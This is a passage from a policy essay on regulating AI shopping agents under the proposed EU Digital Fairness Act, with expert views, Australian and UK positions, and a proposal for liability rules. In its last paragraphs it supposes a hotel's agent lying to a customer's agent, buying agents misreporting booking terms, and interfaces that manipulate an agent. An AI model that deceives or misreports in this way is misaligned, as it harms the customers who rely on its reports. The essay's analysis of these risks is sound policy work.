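In *Digitalregeln* (2026), a collection of experts' first reactions by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, Busch calls the proposal's agent rules particularly important and thinks they fill gaps left by earlier EU laws. He is not a neutral judge, because the Commission's impact assessment draws on his research. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well when AI agents are involved. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026),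 in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the proposal as a whole leaves too much of the work to users. That criticism fits the three levels well, because people setting up a new agent will often pick whatever gets them started fastest.

The proposal is a long way from being law. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments in the Council have taken a position. The regulation would apply 12 months after entering into force and is planned to be fully binding by 2030 at the latest. A breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice, and the Commission could fine firms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for the most widespread infringements. The proposal also bans online interfaces likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers". It is unclear from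 the wording whether the ban covers an interface that manipulates only the consumer's agent.

When the Australian Treasury published its review in October 2025, the government said the ACCC already had the tools it needed and promised to keep reviewing the Australian Consumer Law as agentic AI develops. The government's priorities now include agents that buy on people's behalf, but it has proposed no specific rule for them.

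The argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows what shopping agents will look like. A rule about buttons made sense in 2011 and is now an obstacle. A rule about three levels of independence could become one too if, for instance, agents come to ask for approval only when something unusual happens. In March 2026 the CMA found that most agents still had narrow tasks, which also suggests that there was time to wait, though the field moves quickly.

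Busch thinks acting too late is now a greater risk than acting too early. The EU regulated online platforms only after a few had become dominant, when changing their practices was difficult and expensive. Payment systems and technical standards for agents are still developing, and firms can adapt them cheaply. He also warns that legal uncertainty could keep providers out of Europe or leave consumers who use agents with less protection than those who shop for themselves. Even so, he would start with guidance on how existing rules apply and leave technical requirements until it is clear which standards the industry will adopt.

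The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because some gaps in the law depend more on the technology than others. Rules on what an agent must display or when it must check with the customer will quickly become outdated, but a rule on who is liable for its mistakes need not. The law could provide that a firm offering a buying agent is liable when the agent departs from the customer's recorded instructions, and that a seller's false statement to a customer's agent counts as a false statement to the customer. Neither rule depends on whether agents communicate through websites or direct data exchange.

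Providers could probably bear the cost. If a provider's agent made a million bookings a year and misreported the terms in 0.2% of them, and each error cost a customer €150 on average, the total would be €300,000, or 30 cents a booking, which the provider could add to its price. The provider would also have a reason to reduce the error rate and to keep a record of what the hotel's agent told its own, since it could recover the cost from a hotel that had lied only by using that record.
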